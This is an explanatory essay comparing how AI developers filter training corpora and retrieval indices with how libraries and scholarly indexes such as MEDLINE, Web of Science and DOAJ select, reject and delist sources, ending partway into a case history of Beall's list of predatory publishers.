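# Who decides what enters AI training corpora and retrieval indices, and how

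## How a source gets into an AI system or is kept out

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in outside text in two ways. Before release, a model learns from a training corpus, a collection that typically holds billions of web pages along with books, scientific papers and computer code. After release, many products also consult a retrieval index, a searchable store of pages, while answering, and cite some of what they find. People at AI companies, search companies and the groups that assemble datasets choose what goes into both, and their choices affect what a great many people read and which publishers get credit.

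Librarians and the editors of scholarly indexes were choosing sources long before AI developers were. They have had to write down their criteria, answer the people they turned away and sometimes defend themselves in court. AI developers have a similar job, but with too much material for anyone to read first. The library scholar Lorcan Dempsey thinks the usual vocabulary obscures the similarity. Dempsey writes in *Libraries, AI and Training Collections* that "training data" sounds neutral and routine, and that "training collection" would at least make it clear that someone did the collecting.

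### From web page to training corpus

Take an article on a small regional news site about a town council's vote to close a swimming pool. It can drop out at any of these points:

| Point | Who acts | How the article drops out | Does the site hear of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Site owner | The owner asks crawlers to stay away | The owner made the choice |
| Crawl | Crawl operator | The crawler never reaches the page | Server logs show visits, not omissions |
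| Language and duplicates | Dataset builder | Wrong language, or another copy survives | No |
| Pretraining filters | Dataset builder or developer, sometimes with contractors who label examples | A blocklist, a rule or a low score | No |
| Source weights | Developer | Its group gets little or no share of the mix | No |
| Retrieval index | Search supplier or developer | The index has no entry for the page | Sometimes, through a search company's tools for site owners |
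| Ranking | Search supplier or developer | Other pages come out ahead | Rarely |
| Citation | Developer, through the model's design | The answer links to another page or to none | Only indirectly, from visitor numbers |

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to fetch their pages, a request that crawl operators may honour or ignore. Most builders of open datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages, instead of crawling the web themselves. If Common Crawl's crawler missed a page, the page will be missing from their datasets too, even though nobody decided to exclude it.

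The next steps are easiest to follow in *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models' training data. The institute's researchers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. Filtering by web address, length, symbols, repetition and language removed 84.6% of them, leaving about 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

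Language filtering alone can remove most of the text. In the pipeline that *FLUX* (2026) describes, language detection removed 81% of all tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text), and under 9% reached the last step before duplicate removal. FineWeb, an English corpus, includes a page only if an automatic identifier gave it a score of at least 0.65 for English. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of documents passed and that the other 60% became the raw material for a multilingual corpus. A Basque edition of the pool story might therefore be missing from one corpus and present in another.

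Duplicate removal is a particular problem for local news. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an earlier corpus from the same institute, gives the same news article in several online newspapers as an example of what this step should catch. When pages were nearly identical, the *Olmo 3* team kept the one with the latest crawl date. That rule doesn't favour the newspaper that did the reporting, so an aggregator that copied the pool story a month later could displace the original. The model would still learn the text, but from the aggregator's page. In *Dolma*, a further pass deleted paragraphs that recur across pages, such as the byline under every article by the same author, so a story could stay in the corpus without its writer's name.

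Pretraining filters then remove documents before training starts. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists typical rules from well-known corpora: a document must have between 50 and 100,000 words, an average word length of three to ten characters, punctuation on more than 12% of lines, no more than 30% duplicated lines, and no word from a list of bad words. A forty-word notice of the council's vote would fail the length rule, and a careful court report on a sexual assault could fail the bad-word rule. Xu and colleagues observe that such rules take little computation and are open to inspection, but capture only surface properties. Many developers add a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by how closely they resemble examples its makers chose as good.

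After an article passes these steps, developers still have to decide how much weight it gets in the training mix. *Olmo 3* sorted web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers. The researchers then trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested each on a set of tasks, and used the results to predict the best mixture for the real model. This steeply raised the share of science, mathematics and software pages. Within a topic, they repeated pages with high scores and left out pages with low scores. In one illustrative case, they dropped the bottom 40% and repeated the top 5% seven times. The pool article's weight thus depended on its topic and its score, not on any judgment of the newspaper's quality.

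The final mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty at the start. That ratio understates a document's chance of inclusion, since exact copies made up 67% of what the first filters let through. Of the 9.7 billion documents left after duplicate removal, roughly a third got in, or somewhat fewer if the final count includes repeats.

*Olmo 3* gives an unusually full account, which includes no step at which anyone tells a website it has been excluded. Many people whose writing is in web corpora likewise did not consent to its inclusion or even know about it, according to Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. The same survey says that contract workers who label data often apply values that a client or project manager chose, so the person responsible for a decision may be several steps removed from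 the worker who entered it.

### The retrieval index, and what can be undone

Retrieval uses an index separate from the training corpus. A search supplier builds this index by crawling the web. The supplier may be the AI developer or a company that sells it search results. When a user asks about the pool, the system turns the question into one or more searches, the supplier's software ranks the matching pages, and the model receives text from a few of them. The model then writes an answer with links. The article can be in the training corpus but not the index, or the reverse, and an owner who blocks a training crawler may not have blocked a search crawler.

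The two routes differ most in what happens after a mistake. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly with each batch of text, and afterwards no entry inside the model corresponds to the pool article. If the article turns out to be false, the developer can remove it from the corpus, but the existing model keeps whatever it learned. The sure remedy is to train again without the article, which takes a lot of computing. In *Olmo 3*, developing the base model, the stage that learns from the corpus, used over 90% of the project's overall computing. A page wrongly left out of the corpus also has to wait for the next model.

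Copying between datasets adds further delay. The *Olmo 3* team took its scientific papers with mathematical notation from Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had copied them from another dataset, RedPajama. None of those papers is later than April 2023. The team's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, more than two and a half years before the report came out, so a correction made to an article that summer did not reach the model through that copy. A publisher who persuades one dataset builder to delete its pages has no control over the copies in datasets built from that one.

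An entry in a retrieval index, by contrast, can appear or disappear on any day, and the next answer will reflect the change. Both corrections and unexplained removals therefore take effect quickly.

### Sources that nobody has judged

A blocklist admits every source except those it names, while an allowlist admits only those it names. The choice matters little for a famous newspaper or a notorious spam farm, because someone will have put it on the right list, but it matters for a regional news site that no list-maker has looked at. A blocklist lets that site in by default, along with every new spam site. If the system uses an allowlist, the site stays out, however good it is, until someone with authority over the list adds it. New, small and foreign-language publishers are the most likely to be excluded this way.

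Training pipelines use both blocklists and allowlists. The *Olmo 3* team applied a blocklist of spam and adult sites to the open web, and admitted Wikipedia, Wikibooks and the research-paper site arXiv by name. Blocklists may account for little of what is excluded. In the sample checked for *FLUX*, domains on a public list of unwanted sites accounted for about 0.25% of the tokens. Most exclusions happen when a rule or a classifier rejects an individual page. Software therefore still judges the pages of a site that is on no blocklist, and there is no entry that the site's owner could look up and dispute.

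### Selection and censorship

In 1953, Lester Asheim made an argument, now well known among librarians, about when leaving something out is legitimate. Fifty years later, Pinnell-Stevens still called his essay "the definitive statement" on the subject and applied it to the internet in *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*.

In *Not Censorship But Selection*, Asheim conceded that a reader who can't get *Ulysses* is equally without it whether customs seized the book, a pressure group forced it off the shelf or the librarian chose not to buy it. Limited money and space explain only some of librarians' refusals, since they would turn down some books even if they were free. The standards librarians cite (the author's sincerity, literary merit, the effect on readers, the custom of the community) are largely the ones censors cite, so Asheim distinguished selection from censorship by how people apply them.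 A selector looks for reasons to keep a book and judges the whole work by its contents, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it and seizes on a passage or on the author's politics, race or religion.

Asheim's analogy was a surgeon and a sadist who each cut off a leg. The patient loses the leg either way, but the acts differ. He anticipated the objection that the sadist would also call the operation necessary. He answered that false claims to good motives don't prove that good motives are impossible, and that one must check what a person says against what the person does. That is fair, but it leaves an outsider with little to check. Osburn (1990), in *Impact of Collection Management Practices on Intellectual Freedom*, agreed that motivation is "the pivotal difference". But ordinary selection policies mention format, author, publisher, national origin, date and language, and he wrote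 that anyone listing the possible grounds for censorship would produce the same list.

A Texas case shows how hard it is to establish a motive, even with sworn testimony. Officials in Llano County removed 17 books from a public library, including a history of the Ku Klux Klan, a sex-education book and several picture books about farting. They testified that this was routine weeding under a standard checklist, which allows removal of books that are misleading, damaged, superseded, trivial, irrelevant or available elsewhere. Seven library users called this a pretext and sued. After a two-day hearing, the district judge agreed with them and ordered all 17 books returned. On appeal, one judge would have returned all 17, a second only eight, and a third none, because he thought the users had no constitutional claim. In *Little v. Llano County* (2025), the full Fifth Circuit sided with the third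 judge and dismissed the free-speech claims, partly because nobody in the case could agree on a standard for which removals are forbidden. The court accepted that county commissioners had ordered the removals after complaints from the public, but under its ruling the motive made no legal difference.

Motive is an even weaker guide to AI filters, because the engineer who sets a punctuation threshold has probably never heard of the newspaper it removes. Libraries have the same problem on a smaller scale, and Moody (2005) warned in *Covert censorship in libraries* that library practices can censor, often unconsciously. Asheim's remarks on method apply better to these filters. He complained of censors for whom "four letters have outweighed five hundred pages", and a filter that drops any page with a listed word does the same. A domain blocklist excludes pages because of who published them, which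 he also counted against the censor. None of this makes a spam filter censorship, but a developer, like a librarian, can't settle the matter by saying "we were only selecting for quality".

### What libraries write down

In practice, librarians have come to rely less on good intentions and more on written policies. The American Library Association's *Why Do I Need a Policy?* recommends that every library have a written selection policy stating who is responsible for selecting, what criteria they use, when a book may be removed (for instance, because it is out of date, inaccurate or rarely used) and how people can complain. Osburn thought putting the policy in writing mattered because it makes the librarian accountable.

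A complaint about a library book starts as a conversation. If that doesn't resolve it, the complainant fills in a form, and the American Library Association's *Formal Reconsideration* recommends that the library promptly acknowledge it and explain the steps and timeline. A committee then reads the whole book and weighs it against the criteria in the selection policy. Under the association's *Guidelines for Reconsideration Committees*, the book stays in the collection during the review, and the committee's report includes both majority and minority opinions. The complainant gets a written reply, which should not be a form letter. No single employee may remove a book. The association's *Statement of Policy* would allow appeals from people who want the book kept as well as from those who want it removed.

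Some people game this procedure too, by filing challenges against long lists of titles they found online. The American Library Association suggests allowing one title per form and limiting how many a person may challenge, perhaps to one a month or three a year. But people who can't use the formal route because of these limits may look for another.

Libraries don't always follow these recommendations, and the association also offers advice on administrators who bypass the policy. The sample policy for public libraries covers only "materials currently owned", so an author whose book the library never bought can't use it. Most websites missing from a training corpus are in that author's position.

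### Four tests

Motives are hard to establish, so it makes sense to compare libraries, indexes and AI developers on things that leave evidence. Four questions cover most of that comparison.

- Transparency: can an outsider find out from published material whether a particular source is in or out, which rule put it there and who was responsible for the rule? Policies, source lists and dataset documentation can answer this.
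- Appeal: can the owner of an excluded source get someone to review the decision, and has a review ever changed one? A contact address is weak evidence. Records of reversals are much better.
- Bias: among sources of similar reliability, does the procedure exclude some languages, regions, political leanings or sizes of publisher more often than others? Answering this takes an audit of outcomes, with a measure of reliability that doesn't come from the list under audit.
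- Gaming: can a source that lacks the quality a rule is meant to secure get in by imitating what the rule measures, and how much effort does that take? Field cases and deliberate attacks both bear on it. One experiment that Xu and colleagues cite found that rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed a quality classifier's decision on about 7% of them.

Publishing a filter's rules can make it easier to game. A spammer who knows that more than 12% of lines must contain punctuation can meet the threshold by adding a few full stops.

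## Scholarly indexes: their written rules and rejection records

Scholarly indexes are searchable databases whose staff decide, journal by journal, what goes in. The organisations that run them publish their rules because journals need to know what to submit. Three have enough written records to compare. MEDLINE is the selective core of PubMed, the free database of medical research that the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) runs. Web of Science is a subscription database from the company Clarivate, which also calculates the impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent articles. The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) covers journals that anyone can read for free.

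Some universities and governments base their lists of approved journals on scholarly indexes, according to *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* (2026), a report from Retraction Watch, a news site that covers problems in published research. Authors therefore tend to avoid journals that are no longer indexed.

| | MEDLINE | Web of Science | DOAJ |
|---|---|---|---|
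| Who decides | NLM, on advice from at least two outside consultants | Clarivate's in-house editors | DOAJ's editorial staff |
| Criteria | Five broad elements, no fixed checklist | 24 quality criteria, plus four on influence for the top collections | Open licensing, scholarly standards, a minimum output |
| Wait before reapplying | Two years, then three | From nothing to two years or more | From months to years, with no clear pattern |
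| Who hears an appeal | NLM staff | The editorial team | The editor-in-chief and members of the editorial team |
| What outsiders can see | Yearly totals | Holds and delistings, by name | Yearly totals, and removals by name |

### Checklist or overall judgement

The National Library of Medicine (NLM)'s *MEDLINE Application and Evaluation Process* requires a journal to have a registered ISSN (the eight-digit number that identifies a periodical), a year of publication and 40 peer-reviewed articles before it can apply. All its recent peer-reviewed work must have abstracts. Articles may be in any language, but NLM's *MEDLINE Policies* require English titles and abstracts. NLM staff screen the application and can reject it immediately if they see widespread problems, such as unclear writing, weak ethics checks or an editorial board that fills the journal with its own papers.

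Journals that pass the screening go to a scientific quality review. At least two consultants, usually a scientist and a medical librarian, look at articles from the past two years. They consider scope, editorial policies, scientific rigour, production and impact. The National Library of Medicine's *Journal Selection for MEDLINE* gives sample questions for each, such as whether the data support the conclusions, whether the figures are blurry, and whether the journal covers a subject or a part of the world that the literature neglects. A regional focus can therefore count in a journal's favour. The consultants advise, but the library makes the decision, viewing each journal "comprehensively, rather than basing a decision on a defined list of criteria".

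MEDLINE is harder to game than a punctuation threshold, because a publisher can satisfy every sample question and still not be sure of a place. But a rejected publisher can't point to a rule and show that the journal met it.

Clarivate's *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria* sets out 24 quality criteria in three groups. Seven establish what the journal is and whether Clarivate's editors can reach its staff and read its articles. Nine mostly concern presentation: a publication schedule the journal keeps to, a working website, stated affiliations for authors and board members, abstracts in English, and references in Roman script. Only the last eight require real judgement of the content, for instance whether peer review is effective and whether the citations make sense. An editor can therefore settle most of the 24 from the website and a quick look at some articles.

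Journals that pass all this enter the Emerging Sources Citation Index. To enter the more prestigious collections, they must meet four more criteria on influence. Two of these are partly circular because they expect most authors and most board members to have a publication history in Web of Science already. This favors journals whose contributors publish in places Clarivate has already accepted over journals from fields or regions that the database covers thinly. The effect on newcomers is limited for now, because Clarivate admits them on the 24 quality criteria alone and also gives journals in the emerging-sources index an impact factor.

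DOAJ's standard depends less on influence. DOAJ's *Guide to applying* opens the directory to research journals in any language or subject that publish at least five research articles a year. Staff closely check the copyright and licence terms, which determine whether a journal is open access. They also look at peer review, the editorial board and how many of the articles the editors wrote.

### The end of MEDLINE's committee

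From 1987 until 2025, the Literature Selection Technical Review Committee, a panel of fifteen scientists and medical librarians, advised NLM on journals. In *MEDLINE*, the health-sciences blogger eagledawg (2025) compared the July 25, 2025 version of NLM's selection page with the September 21 version. The July version described the committee and said that NLM's director made the final decision. By September, the consultants had replaced the committee and the sentence about the director was gone. The page still doesn't say who at NLM makes the final decision.

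The committee was also more public than its replacement. The government had to announce its meetings, and the National Institutes of Health's *National Library of Medicine; Notice of Meeting* promised a videocast of the open session. An open session implies a closed one, so outsiders probably never watched members debate a particular journal, but they could find out when the panel met and who was responsible for the result. NLM doesn't describe any meetings of the consultants or name them on its selection page.

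In a notice that September, the National Library of Medicine (2025) wrote that it was reviewing journal selection to "strengthen transparency" and work more efficiently while keeping its standards. The claim of transparency is partly right, because applicants can read the reviewers' sample questions and a detailed appeals policy, but the public now knows less about who decides. The reasons for ending the committee may have had little to do with journals. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* reports that the US health department, to which NLM belongs, disbanded 77 advisory boards in 2025, more than a quarter of its total. In fiscal 2024 it had ended two.

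The National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE Journal Selection Statistics* gives yearly counts, which show how selective the review is:

| Fiscal year | Applications evaluated | Passed scientific review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 559 | 93 | 17% |
| 2024 | 269 | 37 | 14% |
| 2025 | 145 | 11 | 8% |

From 2012 to 2024 the annual pass rate stayed between 11% and 17%, even as the number of applications NLM evaluated fell by half. The 2025 rate was clearly lower, with 11 of 145 applications passing. At the average rate of the previous thirteen years, about 19 would have passed. NLM says it evaluated fewer applications that year because it was updating its process, but this doesn't explain the lower pass rate. Still, a shortfall of eight journals in one disrupted year is weak evidence that the new procedure is stricter, particularly as the fiscal year ended three weeks after NLM announced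 the review. The counts also aren't broken down by country, language or reason for rejection, so they can't be used to look for bias.

### Reasons, waiting periods and appeals

A journal that fails MEDLINE's scientific review gets a summary of the reviewers' feedback. It may not reapply during an embargo of two years after a first failure or three after any later one, and it must publish at least 20 more peer-reviewed articles in that time. The next reviewers disregard whatever it published before the rejection.

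How long a rejected journal must wait before resubmitting to Clarivate depends on the review stage at which it failed. Under Clarivate's *Editorial policies, category change requests, and appeals process*, a journal that fails on basic identification, or for the first time on presentation, may resubmit at once. It must wait a year after a second consecutive failure on presentation, and at least two years after a failure on the quality of its content. Clarivate sends the decision letter only to the publisher. The letter lists the criteria that the journal failed, so the publisher gets a more exact answer than it would from an index without a checklist.

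DOAJ also gives reasons, but at least one publisher disputes that they come from the written rules. The Informing Science Institute, whose journals DOAJ removed, quotes several of the reasons in *What's Going on with DOAJ*, including that board members had links to "questionable publishers". The institute complains that no such criterion exists, that it asked for a list of these publishers, and that DOAJ never answered its appeals. This is only the institute's account, and DOAJ may have had good grounds for suspicion, but a publisher can't fix this kind of fault without knowing which publishers DOAJ means.

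All three organisations accept appeals, and none sends them outside the organisation. NLM's procedure is the narrowest. The publisher must write within 60 days and identify a factual error in the review report that could have substantially changed the outcome. A difference of scientific opinion doesn't count. NLM staff decide within 30 days whether to order a second review, and they may refuse even when the error is clear if they think it made no difference. The second review considers only the original application. If the journal is rejected again, the embargo restarts from the new date, so a publisher that wins a second review can end up waiting longer than one that never appealed. NLM treats its decisions to drop a journal from MEDLINE as final.

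Clarivate accepts appeals only from publishers, not from editors or authors. The publisher must show that the journal was already meeting the criteria Clarivate said it failed, and Clarivate disregards any corrective action taken after the decision. The same editorial team that makes the decisions reviews the evidence, and it can uphold the decision, shorten the embargo or reverse the decision. Clarivate gives appeals lower priority than new submissions and re-evaluations, and sets no deadline for deciding them.

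Appeals can reasonably ignore later corrections, because an appeal is supposed to establish whether the decision was right at the time, and a reformed journal can apply again. But when the embargo on reapplying lasts two years, a journal can remain excluded long after it has fixed the fault.

A publisher can appeal to DOAJ if its journal has been removed or must wait at least a year before reapplying. DOAJ invites the publisher to send evidence to a committee of the editor-in-chief and members of the editorial team, which meets monthly. This is more accommodating than NLM's procedure, though still internal. None of the three organisations includes a record of reversals with its rules, so a publisher can't tell from the rules whether any appeal has succeeded.

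### Holds and delistings

Acceptance isn't permanent. If Clarivate's editors think a concern about an indexed journal is valid, they stop adding its new articles and mark it "On Hold" in a public list while they re-evaluate it. The notice is standard text about "the quality of the content" and gives no details. Clarivate keeps its reviews confidential, and it doesn't pass users' complaints on to the publisher or tell the users what it found.

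In *Why journals are put on hold in Web of Science Core Collection* (April 2026), Clarivate calls a hold neutral but says it eventually delists about 85% of the journals it holds. Authors therefore have reason to treat a hold as a sign that delisting is likely. Clarivate attributes the high rate to editors checking carefully before they impose a hold, but the rate could also be high because editors seldom change their minds afterward. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the case files.

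Since 2023, Clarivate has used AI tools to help choose which journals to re-evaluate first, and outside reports can also trigger a review. In March 2026, Retraction Watch published an investigation of compulsory citations at the *International Journal of Surgery*. A week later, Clarivate paused coverage of a group of surgery journals, including a leading one.

Clarivate put *Cureus* and *Heliyon*, mega-journals that publish thousands of papers a year, on hold in September 2024, and the two holds ended differently. In UKSG's *Web of Science puts mega-journals Cureus and Heliyon on hold* (2024), a repost of a Retraction Watch report, the Cambridge researcher Nick Wise called it a big decision to take on two journals that had grown so fast.

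*Cureus* is a medical journal that Springer Nature bought in late 2022. *Cureus is a very strange journal*, a blog post by Ernst (2026), reproduces much of Retraction Watch's coverage of what followed. The journal had retracted about 125 papers since the purchase and closed six "channels" that critics described as disguised paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers). In August 2025 it stopped letting authors suggest their own peer reviewers. Clarivate still delisted it. A spokesperson said journals are removed when they no longer meet the 24 criteria, but did not say which ones *Cureus* had failed. She said holds last about six weeks on average, and longer for publishers who engage with the company, while *Cureus* had been on hold for thirteen months.

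A statement from Cureus (2025) dates the delisting to October 27. Articles from January 2018 to late September 2024 stayed in Web of Science, but later ones were left out. A doctor who published a sound case report in December 2024 therefore lost coverage because of a judgement on the whole journal, and had no right to appeal. The report could still appear in PubMed and Google Scholar, where *Cureus* remained. Cureus later said it could reapply in October 2027, which matches the standard two-year embargo.

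*Heliyon*, from Elsevier's Cell Press, was just as exposed. It published over 17,000 papers in 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Mega-journal Heliyon retracts hundreds of papers after internal audit* (2026), and had been retracting around two dozen a year. Elsevier then audited everything the journal had published. In *Lessons from a large-scale audit*, Clear (2026), a communications director at Elsevier, describes 18 months of work on more than 40,000 articles, in which software detected duplicated text and images, and people made the final decisions. The audit led to 1,197 notices: 687 retractions, 317 corrections, 108 editor's notes, 80 expressions of concern and five withdrawals or removals. Meanwhile, the journal's output fell to 3,168 papers in 2025. Clarivate lifted the hold on May 14, 2026 and added the missing articles.

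Clarivate doesn't comment on individual journals, so outsiders can't be sure why it kept *Heliyon* and delisted *Cureus*. It may be because Clarivate's written rules have, since 2024, allowed an exception for publishers who review all suspect content, retract what is unsound and prevent a repeat. *Heliyon*'s publisher, Elsevier, fits that description better than *Cureus*'s does. The audit was also more selective than a delisting. It led Elsevier to issue notices affecting about 3% of *Heliyon*'s content, by Elsevier's own count, and to leave the rest in good standing, whereas delisting *Cureus* excluded good and bad papers alike.

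The exception also gives publishers a motive to retract. Clarivate says a journal must, in most cases, retract papers to have a hold lifted. In the comments on Retraction Watch's February report, someone who claimed to have written three of the retracted papers objected that the audit had found only "non-related references", not fabrication. Another commenter replied that the authors had added six papers to one reference list after peer review, and that a co-author had reviewed another of the three papers. The comments can't settle the dispute, but they do show that when a publisher decides which papers to retract, authors have to contest the decision with the publisher rather than Clarivate.

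*eLife* is an unusual case because Clarivate named the rule it applied, so the journal's defenders can dispute it. The journal publishes papers together with the reviewers' comments, even when they are unfavourable. infoDOCKET, a news site for librarians, quotes *eLife*'s executive director, Damian Pattinson, as saying that Clarivate had not identified any reviewed paper as lacking in quality. Clarivate objected to the publishing model itself. Under its policy, it indexes only those articles in such a journal that peer review has supported, and gives the journal no impact factor.

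NLM, a public library, is less open about its MEDLINE holds than the private company is about its own. It tells the journal what the concerns are and stops processing new content, typically for seven to ten months, but its policy doesn't mention a public notice. The news that NLM had stopped indexing *Scientific Reports*, a very large general-science journal, came in October 2026 from Retraction Watch's *Scientific Reports on hold in PubMed while NLM reevaluates journal* (2026). The journal linked the review to its "significant growth in recent years", and NLM does monitor changes in publication volume.

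### What 50,367 rejections contain

Cases like these concern journals that were already indexed. Far more journals are never accepted, and outsiders rarely see why, but Frantsvåg obtained DOAJ's record of 50,367 rejections from March 2014 to September 2025 for *Reasons journals are not found in DOAJ* (2026). The article discloses that he had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so other researchers can't check the analysis against the data. It also discloses that he sat on DOAJ's advisory board until the end of 2021 and that a DOAJ staff member commented on a draft.

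Many of the entries were repeats, since a journal can be rejected several times. Frantsvåg kept only the last rejection for each set of ISSNs and discarded obvious junk, such as applications with the ISSN 0000-0000 or one ISSN that drew 43 rejections. That left 32,888 entries. He then removed 5,136 whose ISSNs matched a journal now in DOAJ, 1,655 duplicate titles and 1,047 more whose titles matched a DOAJ journal. The remaining 25,050 journals were rejected and never got in, more than the 22,640 journals DOAJ listed in February 2026.

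To find the reasons, Frantsvåg searched the comments in which DOAJ's staff had recorded each case. This is a crude instrument. A search for "ISSN" finds comments that report a problem and also comments that report none, and although he tried to adjust for this, he calls the results "very rough estimates". A journal can appear under several headings. These are the main ones, with each count as a share of the 25,050:

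| Problem in DOAJ's comments | Journals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright information missing, unclear or contradictory | 9,580 | 38% |
| Web links that don't lead to the required information | 9,390 | 37% |
| ISSN missing, unregistered or belonging to another title | 6,909 | 28% |
| Journal or publisher already excluded for a period | 3,198 | 13% |
| False claims about indexing, or bogus metrics | 1,504 | 6% |
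| Editors or local authors dominate the contents | 1,495 | 6% |
| Too little research published | 1,312 | 5% |
| Peer review not robust | 841 | 3% |
| Judged predatory | 722 | 3% |

"Predatory" here means that a journal charges authors but doesn't deliver the peer review it promises.

DOAJ's rejections are unevenly distributed across countries. Frantsvåg divided each country's share of the rejections by its share of the journals in the directory. Indian journals make up 10.1% of the rejections and 1.8% of the directory, a ratio of 5.56. The ratio is 7.70 for Nigeria and 0.17 for the United Kingdom. In approximate counts, 2,500 Indian journals were rejected and 412 are in the directory. The corresponding counts are 450 and 53 for Nigeria, and 430 and 2,263 for the United Kingdom.

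### Poor journals or poor paperwork

These figures could mean that DOAJ rejects bad journals and some countries produce more of them, or that it rejects decent journals whose editors can't manage the form. The listed reasons seem to favour the second explanation. All the headings that bear directly on scholarly quality or honesty, including a few too small for the table, account for 6,310 matches, which would be only a quarter of the total even if no journal appeared twice. Other problems, such as copyright statements and dead-end links, are ones an editor could fix in an afternoon with some help.

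Some editors evidently did fix these problems. When cleaning the data, Frantsvåg removed about 6,200 rejected journals because they matched one that is now in DOAJ. That is roughly a fifth of all journals ever rejected. (The article gives 7,838, but that number includes duplicate titles.) About 13% of the rejected journals used a licence the publisher had written itself, which also suggests inexperience. Fewer than 1% of journals in DOAJ do this, and nearly all of them use a standard licence.

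But the counts understate poor quality, because DOAJ's staff reject many applications straight away for a wrong ISSN or a contradictory licence, before anyone examines the peer review. If a journal with sham peer review also has a broken copyright page, the comment may mention only the copyright page. None of the 3,198 exclusions shows its original reason. A wrong ISSN is also ambiguous, since it can be a typing mistake or an attempt to pass as another journal.

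Fee data don't settle whether most rejected journals are predatory either. Predatory journals charge authors by definition, so if they made up most of the rejections, few rejected journals should be free to publish in. But 62.2% of rejected journals reported charging no fees, almost the same as the 62.4% in DOAJ, which counts somewhat against most of them being predatory. However, Frantsvåg had expected no-fee journals to be more common among the rejected than in DOAJ, because they have less money to spend on meeting its standards. Predatory journals among the rejected could be offsetting that effect. The figures for rejected journals are also unchecked claims, which tend to make journals look better than they are. For example, 59% of rejected journals named a service that preserves their articles, against 39% of those in DOAJ, but many of the named services were dubious.

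The country ratios are just as hard to interpret. Each compares DOAJ's rejections with its own acceptances, so it can't show what share of a country's journals deserved a place. Frantsvåg also compared the rejections with ROAD, a register of open-access publications kept by the international ISSN office. On this measure, India's ratio falls to 2.41 and Türkiye's falls from 2.60 to 1.12, so Turkish journals are rejected about as often as their numbers in the register would suggest. The United Kingdom's ratio rises to 0.42. Nigeria's rises to 18.04, but ROAD has so few Nigerian entries that most of the rejected journals can't be among them. Frantsvåg mentions Nigeria's reputation for predatory publishing, which he calls partly anecdotal and traces to the days of Beall's list, a librarian's blocklist of publishers.

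Journals in languages other than English don't all do worse at DOAJ, as they should if its procedure simply favoured English. Journals that list English first have a ratio of 1.04. The ratio is near 2.5 for Indonesian and Turkish and 1.9 for Arabic, but around 0.5 for Spanish and French and 0.3 for Polish and Italian. This pattern fits differences in money, training and experience at least as well as it fits a bias towards English, although an editor who struggles with English instructions will also fill in the form badly. Türkiye may provide a natural test, because DOAJ spent 2025 teaching Turkish editors to make the information on their websites consistent. If their rejection rate falls while the articles stay much the same, paperwork was a large part of the problem.

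Frantsvåg concludes that many rejected journals lack knowledge and resources and might well merit a place. That is plausible, and the later acceptances support it for some of them. Paperwork still matters for a directory of open-access journals, because a reader who can't tell what a licence permits can't safely reuse the article. The records don't show how often DOAJ wrongly rejects good journals. Nobody took a sample of the 25,050 journals, hid the application forms and asked specialists to judge the articles, so the rate could be low or very high, and so could any difference between countries.

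Rejection records also leave out journals that never applied. Frantsvåg set aside those that DOAJ had rejected or removed and found about 41,000 entries in ROAD that might qualify, some 18,000 more than DOAJ lists. Some of the 18,000 aren't journals, and some editors probably know their journals would fail. Other editors may never have heard of DOAJ or may have nobody to fill in the form.

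## Beall's list of predatory publishers: a case history

From 2012 until January 2017, Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, listed on his blog publishers that he believed were exploiting authors for their fees. Publishers did not apply to be on the list, whereas a journal has to apply to MEDLINE, Web of Science or DOAJ before it can be rejected. Beall made the decisions alone, and universities and governments in many countries came to rely on them.

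### From a blue folder to an official blocklist

In 2008 Beall began receiving ungrammatical emails from unfamiliar journals that wanted his papers. He told Esposito (2016), in *Jeffrey Beall*, that he printed them out, kept them in a blue folder and eventually posted a short list of the senders. He first called such publishers "predatory" in a 2010 article, and in January 2012 he started *Scholarly Open Access*, the blog that made the list famous.

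Beall also kept a Watchlist for borderline cases, but he writes in *What I learned from predatory publishers* that people treated it no differently from the main list. The main list's full title referred to "potential, possible, or probable" predatory publishers, but Beall didn't mark which word applied to which publisher.

*Predatory Journals and Perished Articles* (Narimani and Dadkhah, 2017) gives Beall's count as 18 publishers in 2011 and 923 in 2016. An early edition of the list, preserved on an Indonesian university's website as *Daftar Jurnal Predator Beall* (Beall, 2022), reports growth from 23 publishers to over 225 in a single year. Beall took this as evidence that predatory publishing was spreading fast. It probably was, but the list would also have grown as more people heard of it and sent him tips.

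An introduction to the list, reproduced in Kherson State University's *List of Publishers*, advised scholars to read the available reviews and decide for themselves, and hoped that promotion committees would do the same. Many institutions instead treated the list as a rule. Beall wrote that many universities refused academic credit for papers in listed journals. According to Yeates, in *After Beall's 'List of predatory publishers'*, the Australian Business Deans Council removed a number of journals from its ranking in 2016 solely because they were on the list. Although the list was a tool for deciding where to submit papers, the *Journal of Threatened Taxa* also used it to restrict citations, making authors leave out references to papers from listed publishers. Teixeira da Silva and Tsigaris, in *What Value Do Journal Whitelists and Blacklists Have in Academia?*, found this rule still in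 force a year and a half after the list had closed.

### Criteria without a threshold

Beall published his criteria. The third edition, Beall (2015), *Criteria for Determining Predatory Open-Access Publishers*, includes clear cases of deception, such as invented impact factors, surprise invoices and scholars named as editors without their permission. It also includes things that a poor or inexperienced publisher might do honestly, such as using a Gmail address, misspelling words on its website or giving a journal a very broad title. One item concerns business behaviour that "rises to level of sheer greed". Beall didn't specify how many criteria a publisher had to meet, or which ones counted most.

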